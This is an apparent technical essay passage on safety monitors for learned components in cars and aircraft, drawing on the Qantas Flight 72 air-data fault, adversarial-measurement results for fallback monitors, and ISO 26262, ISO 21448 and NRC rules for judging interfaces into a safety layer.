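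Three units supplied flight data to the aircraft's control computers. One began to send brief false values, or spikes, among its correct readings. Many of the spikes probably arose when the unit's processor put one quantity's label on another's value. The unit sent the false air data as valid, and a checksum computed after the mix-up would have matched.

The most important of these quantities was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers protect the aircraft by pushing the nose down. For most quantities, the computers used the middle value of the three units, which a single bad unit cannot shift far. But two of the three angle-of-attack sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, making the middle value wrong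 even if the left sensor was correct. The designers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and added a filter.

If either of these two readings differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computers kept using the last valid average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, however, they accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third sensor or applying their usual limit on how fast the value could change, so they used a second spike if it arrived at that moment. The table shows the values that reproduced the first dive in the manufacturer's simulation.

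| Time since the first spike began | Reading from sensor 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| before the spike | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | a spike, then normal readings | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 26° |
| after 1.6 s | normal | falls gradually towards 2.3° |

The limit on rapid changes, meant to suppress spikes, now slowed the return to the correct value. According to the ATSB, the computers commanded nose-down for about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots' controls had no effect on pitch.

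Each computer also ran the same calculation in two separate channels and compared the results. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but they worked from one specification, and both channels had the same gap. The channels read the sensors at slightly different times, so their results differed enough to raise a fault, and another computer took over. That computer's filter had the same gap, and the aircraft dived again less than three minutes after the first dive.

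The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours. The filter had an excellent record, but it was not sound, because one pattern of bad data from a single unit could pass through it. The ATSB reports that Airbus has since redesigned the filter so that false data from any one unit does not affect the result.

The old design did block this fault near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the angle of attack stayed too high for two seconds. The computers would reject a faulty unit after one second, so spikes from one unit could never last long enough to trigger the protection.

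### Adding caution but never removing it

The false data on Flight 72 switched on a protection when the aircraft didn't need it. A popular way to use learned information safely is to let it add caution but never remove any, and that rule doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

In the car, such a rule might be to brake if either the lidar detector or the learned component reports an obstacle. If the lidar detector reports one, the car brakes whatever the learned component does, so a fault in the learned component cannot cause a missed stop. Showing this requires no analysis of the network. The rule still works with a shared encoder or a link from upstream of M, because learned information can only make the car brake more often.

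For the same reason, the rule cannot reduce needless braking, which was the purpose of the lane link.

Needless braking is also dangerous. Suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 12 metres apart, and the one in front brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. At the braking rate used earlier, 7.5 metres per second squared, both cars take 15 metres to stop. The car behind also travels 15 metres before it starts braking, so the 12-metre gap is three metres too short. The second car hits the stopped one at about 6.7 metres per second, or 24 kilometres per hour.

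The value of an added warning depends on how often it is wrong. If a learned warning causes 1,000 needless emergency stops for every collision it prevents, it does more harm than good once more than one in 1,000 of those stops leads to an equally serious crash. Designers can reduce the harm by giving the learned warning a milder effect, such as releasing the throttle, and reserving full braking for the lidar detector. They must also be sure that the "cautious" action is safer in the situation, since stopping is usually cautious on an empty street but not on a railway crossing.

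### When the check reads false data

Even a check that is sound whatever M sends can fail if its own measurements are wrong. Bansal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all sensors work. Al-Eryani drops that assumption in a simulated mobile network where a learned controller balances the load between cells. A monitor switches to a simple fallback controller if a cell is in danger of overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker may control, and others come from inside the base stations.

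Earlier guarantees for such monitors assumed that measurement errors were absent or random, but an attacker can choose errors that always point the wrong way. Al-Eryani considers an attacker who controls any *q* measurement channels, with no measurement noise. He proves that a monitor can then keep the system safe without interrupting the learned controller unnecessarily if and only if the safety-relevant quantities can still be worked out after removing any 2*q* channels.

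If three speed sensors read 10, 10 and 20 metres per second and at most one is wrong, the speed must be 10. With only two sensors, reading 10 and 20, either could be wrong. More generally, tolerating *q* wrong sensors takes at least 2*q* + 1 identical sensors. Flight 72 had three units and one was faulty, so the computers had enough information to reject the spikes, but the filter did not use it at the critical moment.

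With too few channels, a monitor cannot maintain both safety and availability. The following example applies this argument to lidars that cover the same stretch of road, one of which may report anything.

| Number of lidars | Can S always brake for a real obstacle? | Can S also avoid needless braking? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no |
| 2 | yes, by braking if either reports an obstacle | no |
| 3 | yes, by braking if at least two report one | yes |

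The table applies only when the other lidars are correct. If fog blinds all three lidars, they count as three wrong channels, and the third lidar gives no protection.

In the best strategy that Al-Eryani finds, the monitor checks every state consistent with its measurements and switches to the fallback if any of them is too close to the limit. Braking when either of two lidars reports an obstacle is an example of this strategy. In one simulated attack, a monitor that used a single estimate, which the attacker could choose, never intervened, and the load deviation reached 52.9 times the safe limit. A monitor that checked every consistent state kept the deviation to 0.58 times the limit.

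Noise makes this caution more restrictive because it widens the range of states the monitor has to consider. In Al-Eryani's example, the learned controller should be free to run up to 0.20 of the limit, and the monitor steps in at 0.30, so the uncertainty must stay below 0.10. At one noise level, the uncertainty was 0.066, and the learned controller could run. With a little more than three times as much noise, it was 0.22, and the monitor might step in even when the learned controller should be free to run. The system stays safe but may lose the benefit of the learned controller.

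The attacker also keeps some influence in every case. Anyone who can push the real load up to the trigger can force the fallback to take over. A faulty learned driver can influence S in the same way, by repeatedly proposing actions that S has to reject.

Measurements that the untrusted part cannot alter help most. With two trusted counters inside the base stations, the simulated six-cell network tolerated one corrupted channel. Three were enough to work out the load by themselves, so the network then tolerated false data on all six phone-based channels at once. These figures are for a small linear model, and a car's sensors are harder to describe. The comparison is still a reason to give S a few measurements of its own, such as wheel speeds, rather than more data that has passed through the learned software. If a monitor reads only messages from the agents it supervises, those agents can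 alter everything it reads, so by Al-Eryani's argument it cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel.

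## How do safety standards accept or reject an interface?

An engineer who believes a connection is safe must also convince an assessor. In the car industry, the assessor usually works from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It is not a law, and a car can be approved for the road without it. According to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association, most contracts for car electronics still require compliance, and engineers generally regard it as the minimum they would have to show in court.

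### Integrity levels

The procedure starts with a list of the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause. The team gives each event three ratings. Severity runs from 0 (no injuries) to 3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm. Controllability runs from 0 to 3, and a high number means the people involved can hardly prevent the harm.

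The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) through a table, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. If no rating is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three.

| Sum of the ratings | Level |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 8 | ASIL B |
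| 9 | ASIL C |
| 10 | ASIL D |

QM stands for quality management, which means that ordinary good development practice is enough.

Suppose the automated car does not brake for a stopped vehicle in its lane. Severity is 3 because people may die, exposure is 4 because the car spends most of its time in traffic, and controllability is 3 because nobody inside is watching the road. The sum is 10, so the event gets ASIL D. If an attentive driver could normally brake in time, controllability would be 2 and the level would be ASIL C.

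The team sets a safety goal for each hazardous event, and the requirements derived from that goal inherit its Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously engineers have to work. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) finds that, in one table of error-handling methods, only graceful degradation is highly recommended for ASIL C, while independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended for ASIL D.

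For software, ZVEI advises analysts not to estimate failure probabilities. Hardware wears out, but a software fault either violates a safety requirement or doesn't, and engineers have to add a measure if it does. This is the all-or-nothing fault model again, with every f set to 1. An engineer who follows this advice can't justify an arrow into the monitor S by showing that faults rarely cross it.

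Two redundant elements can share a safety requirement, and each then needs a lower level. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits as C plus A or B plus B for an ASIL D requirement, B plus A for ASIL C, and A plus A for ASIL B. Architects use this split, called decomposition, when a complex element cannot meet the rigour of a high level, but it is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. A Simplex car takes the idea further by assigning the whole requirement to catch missed obstacles to S and none of it to the learned detector M.

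### Sharing a computer

If M and S run on the same control unit, all the software on that unit must meet the highest level required of any part, unless engineers show that the parts are free from interference. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the usual evidence. A memory protection unit keeps each partition out of the others' memory, a watchdog enforces the order and duration of tasks, and end-to-end protection covers messages between control units.

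ZVEI calls the first option "maximum ASIL" design and the second "mixed ASIL". Maximum ASIL avoids the work of partitioning, but here it would mean developing M to ASIL D, which nobody knows how to do for a large neural network. The remaining options are mixed ASIL and a separate computer. In a mixed ASIL design, the mechanism that separates the partitions has to meet ASIL D, and it reduces performance somewhat whenever the processor switches between them. According to the 2018 paper, automated vehicles tend to have one central computer, where separation is especially hard to establish. The earlier example of a shared cache that slowed a program 300-fold helps explain why.

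### Freedom from interference is not independence

In ISO 26262, two elements have *freedom from interference* if no cascading failure between them could violate a safety requirement. They have *independence* if no common-cause failure could do so either. This is how exida, a company that certifies products to the standard, explains the terms in its guide to the 2011 edition.

If the lane detector B and the obstacle detector M share an encoder, they still have freedom from interference, because no path leads from one to the other. But if an encoder fault that corrupts both can violate a safety requirement, they lack independence in the ISO sense. The "independent" functions in Synergistic Simplex therefore satisfy a condition close to freedom from interference, the weaker of the two ISO terms.

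Both definitions allow harmless failures. If a fault in M makes S log a wrong statistic that nobody uses for braking, M and S can still have freedom from interference. An engineer can therefore accept an arrow by showing that no dangerous failure can propagate along it.

The definitions also have a gap. A cascading failure begins with an element that fails, meaning that it can no longer perform its required function. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, points out that one element might make another fail while performing its own function correctly. For example, M could process a crowded street correctly but generate so much memory traffic that S reports late.

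The same gap affects accuracy. Suppose B's specification allows it to misplace 1 boundary in 100. A misplaced boundary within that limit is not a failure of B, but it may still cause S to release the brakes. An analyst who looks only for failures of B will miss this, so it is safer to check what S does with *any* output B might produce.

### Dependent failure analysis

Engineers establish independence through a dependent failure analysis. It proceeds roughly as follows.

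1. List the pairs of elements whose independence the safety argument relies on, such as M and S.
2. For each pair, go through a checklist of things that could make both fail, or make one cause the other to fail.
3. For each possibility, decide whether the result could violate a safety requirement.
4. If it could, add a measure or change the design, and repeat the analysis.

A checklist matters because the aim is to find connections missing from the dependency graph. *DFA failure initiators*, from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, lists five groups of possible causes. For M and S, these groups lead to questions such as the following.

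| Group | Question for the car |
|---|---|
| shared resources | Do both use the same operating system, library or settings file? |
| communication | What does S do if a message from M is false, late, repeated or missing? |
| shared inputs | Does one component supply the same data to both? |
| unintended impact | Can M overwrite S's memory or use up its processor time? |
| development | Did the same people build both with the same tools? |

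The development group includes a "social-cultural context" shared by different people. S-CORE applies this group only where the safety argument depends on the two elements being developed differently.

M and S both read the lidar L, a dependency that the graph rule in Synergistic Simplex leaves out. Synergistic Simplex assumes that no sensor fails, but a dependent failure analysis lists L in the "shared inputs" row and requires the engineers to address it. They could develop the lidar to the level of the braking requirement, have S detect a blocked lens, or add a second sensor.

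ISO 26262 gives no numerical limit for step 3, so the verdict depends on expert judgement. Under IEC 61508, the general industrial standard that ISO adapted for road vehicles, engineers assess common causes by answering set questions about the design. The resulting score determines the factor β, the share of failures that affect both components together. Scores are easier to compare between projects than judgements, but they don't measure how often a particular encoder causes errors in both detectors that depend on it.

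### The steering lock

ZVEI analyzes an interface that resembles the disputed lane link. A steering-column lock must engage only when the car is standing still, and its software receives the car's speed from another control unit. The analysts consider each way the speed could be wrong.

If the software receives a speed above zero while the car is parked, the lock stays open, which is inconvenient but safe. If it receives a speed of zero while the car is moving, the steering may lock. The analysts therefore require the software to forward a speed of zero only if the message carrying it has passed its end-to-end check. They also send the designers of the whole system a requirement that the speed itself arrive with ASIL D.

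An end-to-end check cannot detect a speed that the sender measured wrongly, so the sender must also meet the receiver's integrity level. Only errors in the dangerous direction create this requirement.

The lane link has the same structure. A report that the obstacle is in the next lane can cancel braking, just as a report that the speed is zero can lock the steering. If S relies on the lane report, B inherits ASIL D for that report.

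### Do the standards prohibit the lane link?

Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable learned information. They cite ISO 26262 and DO-178C, the software standard for aircraft, but don't point to a specific clause in either. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that such use is "typically prohibited" and that designers "traditionally" avoid it.

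Safety functions can sometimes use data from lower-integrity software. ZVEI states that QM software must not perform safety functions, but it also describes safety-related data passing through QM software, provided that the receiver can detect corruption. For example, a plausibility check would reject a speed of 0 km/h that arrives 20 milliseconds after a reading of 100 km/h. In aviation, Sha's Level A autopilot takes steering commands from a Level C guidance system. This is a weaker precedent for using a neural network, because Level C software has still gone through a conventional certification process.

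The statement is about right as a description of *dependence*. S may depend on B only if B meets the level S needs, and no current method can show that for a large network. The restriction comes from what engineers would have to prove about B, and the absence of a path between B and M doesn't prove it. Theorem 2 of Synergistic Simplex assumes that the lanes are correct, so someone still has to demonstrate that they are.

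### Data entering a reactor's safety channel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dealt with a similar question when nuclear plants replaced analogue controls with computers. A plant has several redundant safety channels, and operators want modern control rooms to exchange data with those channels.

The first criterion in NRC's *Highly Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), a draft of the guidance, is that a safety channel must not depend on outside information. This is close to Sha's distinction, since the channel may receive outside data as long as it does not need them. Under such a rule, the lane link fails whether or not a path joins B and M, because the test concerns where the information comes from.

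Another NRC draft requires a system to process exchanged data without harming the safety function of either channel involved or of any other channel independent of them. Every message must have a predetermined format, with the same information in the same place. The receiver must store incoming data at fixed memory locations, separate from outgoing data. These rules block some of the ways Joe's quicksort could have damaged the rest of his program. The 2007 draft also waives much of its detail for systems whose safety divisions do not communicate with one another and have at most a simple one-way link with non-safety equipment.

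NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2009) states that staff will judge plants by its methods unless the licensee has an acceptable alternative. A plant operator who wanted S to depend on B could therefore propose an alternative, but would have to justify it to the regulator. NRC incorporated the guidance into Regulatory Guide 1.152 in July 2023.

This strictness is more practical for a reactor's safety channel than for a car's, because shutting down a reactor is nearly always the cautious action, while stopping a car in traffic creates a new hazard.

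### Wrong without any malfunction

Every procedure described so far is designed mainly to find parts that break or were built incorrectly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. A learned detector can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware is sound and its code does what the programmers intended.

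ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they find. If a requirement states that a car shall detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre, enough testing will always reveal a case where the perception system violates it. Engineers can make such cases rarer but cannot eliminate them. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at BMW, where the framework supported the approval of the Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that system design has to allow for this.

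Simple driver assistance avoids much of the difficulty because a driver is watching. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. No driver can hold the car against an extreme steering movement, so a simple limiter, which is built to ASIL D and needs no camera, prevents one. The driver can correct the milder errors that remain, so the learned component can have a requirement such as one failure per 1,000 hours, which field tests can check. Once the driver is allowed to look away, the system can't rely on the driver to correct those errors, and perception itself has to meet demanding safety requirements.

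Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argued in February 2026 that even components rated QM can cause hazards. Their example is a learned module that decides whether a car is on a motorway, where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. The car is on an ordinary road beside the motorway, but the module mistakenly places it on the motorway. The car then offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. They rate this event 2 each for severity, exposure and controllability. The sum is 6, so the event is QM.

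That label is one point away from ASIL A. If drivers with their hands off the wheel react too slowly, controllability becomes 3 and the sum becomes 7. The module influences this rating because its mistake leads drivers to let go. Abbaspour and colleagues constructed this example and assumed that the remaining risk is too high instead of measuring it. The example therefore shows that a QM label can hide a hazard, but not how often this happens.

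### The newer standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its abilities fall short, as in the motorway example. If an event's severity and controllability are both rated above zero, the team has to assess the remaining risk, whatever the event's ASIL. The team compares that risk with an acceptance criterion, for instance that the automated car be at least as safe as a competent human driver. This comparison uses probabilities, which ZVEI's method leaves out for software.

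ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for learned components in cars. Engineers derive safety requirements for the network, link each one to requirements on the training data, monitor the network after release, and approve it again after any change. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, applies beyond cars. The National Academies cite it for the principle that a design may combine inherently safe elements, safeguards and predictable human behaviour, so safety need not depend on one component being right.

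Werling and colleagues find a gap in the car standards. ISO 21448 calls for dividing the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its components, but it is vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 takes those targets as given. By their account, neither standard specifies how accurate B's lanes must be before S may read them.

Abbaspour and colleagues' requirements show how hard it is to write such targets consistently. The motorway module must be right at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99 per cent target allows 1,800 errors while the other allows one. The car must also request a safe state when the module's confidence falls below 0.80, but this doesn't catch errors the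 module makes with high confidence.

In October 2024, ISO registered a new project to revise Part 9 of ISO 26262, which contains the rules on decomposition, coexistence and dependent failures.

### How BMW combines imperfect sensors

BMW's approach is to build a redundant system, measure how often each part is wrong, and calculate the risk for the whole car. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a camera, a lidar and a radar, where the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In their example, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively in 1,000 encounters. Adjusted for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters.

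Testing the complete car as a black box would require about 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many as when the structure is known.

The saving depends on assuming that the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues do only for a first analysis. Suppose that heavy spray, for example, blinds all three sensors in 1 encounter out of 10,000. The failure rate of the vote then rises to about 11 in 100,000, ten times the estimate. The 1,000 encounters are too few to rule this out. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in any of them, engineers could conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that joint misses are rarer than about 3 in 1,000. Engineers who calculate the failure rate of a combination from its components need less data on each component, but they still need a great deal of data on how the components fail together.

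### Three interfaces into the monitor

We now apply these procedures to three interfaces in the running example. S must brake for any obstacle in the car's path that M has missed, and this requirement is rated ASIL D. We reach each verdict from the rules above, but a real assessor would have far more detail to consider.

| Interface | Rule in Synergistic Simplex | Verdict under ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
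| lane boundaries from B, which can cancel braking | accept | reject |
| cleaned point cloud from E, in place of the raw scan | reject | reject |
| proposed trajectory, which S tests before the car follows it | no ban, since S does not depend on it | accept, with conditions |

A wrong lane boundary can stop S from braking for a car straight ahead. This cascading failure violates the ASIL D requirement, so the interface is unacceptable even if B and M have separate encoders.

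A designer could try to justify the link with numbers under ISO 21448. In the earlier figures, a monitor that reads lanes lets 0.4 missed obstacles per million situations reach the driving command if faults in B and M are independent, and 40 if a tenth of the faults are shared. If the car meets such a situation every 10 kilometres, these rates become 0.04 and 4 dangerous events per million kilometres. Abbaspour and colleagues use a limit of one per million kilometres as an illustration, which the first car would meet and the second would exceed. To show that joint faults are rare enough, the designer would need about 120,000 separate situations with no joint faults, or 1.2 million kilometres of varied driving. Even then, this one type of failure would take up the entire risk allowance, and the ASIL D requirement on S would still not be satisfied.

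Changing the interface is more promising. S could use wheel and steering sensors to calculate the strip of road the car will cover if it keeps its present course. It would brake for any missed obstacle in that strip, whatever B reports, and use the lanes only to judge obstacles outside it. A lane error could then no longer stop S from braking for a car straight ahead. Before a bend, however, the strip runs off the road until the car begins to turn, so S would have to ignore the lanes there or slow the car down. The evidence would be a proof for the strip, a limit on sudden steering, and tests with deliberately misplaced lanes.

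Suppose E cleans a point cloud by removing reflections from rain and spray, and both M and S read the result. If E mistakes the back of a trailer for spray, neither M nor S can detect the trailer. In the analysis, this fault appears under "shared inputs".

S could keep the raw scan and accept a deletion only if the point passes a simple test, such as having no close neighbours. But at the far end of the guaranteed range, only two beams may hit an obstacle, so its points can look as isolated as those from raindrops. The designer would have to recalculate which obstacles S is certain to detect under the new test, and lower the car's speed limit to match the shorter range. If the only purpose is to give M better data, E can clean M's copy and leave S's unchanged, which needs no new argument about S.

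The planner uses M's obstacle list to propose a trajectory, so the trajectory depends on M. S can still read it safely because S tests the trajectory and brakes the car if the test fails. The engineers need evidence that the test never passes an unsafe trajectory, that S can still stop the car after a rejection, and that no command reaches the steering or brakes by another route. Replies that arrive late or out of order must count as rejections.

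They also have to show that the car follows the trajectory that S tested. S's approval no longer holds if a steering fault takes the car off that trajectory, so S has to compare the trajectory with the car's measured motion and brake if they diverge. At 15 metres per second, a car whose heading is wrong by two degrees drifts 0.3 metres off its path in nearly 0.6 seconds, while travelling 8.6 metres. If S brakes only after the car has drifted 0.3 metres, it has to add those 8.6 metres to the car's stopping distance, and the strip it checks for obstacles has to be wide enough to cover the drift while the car brakes.
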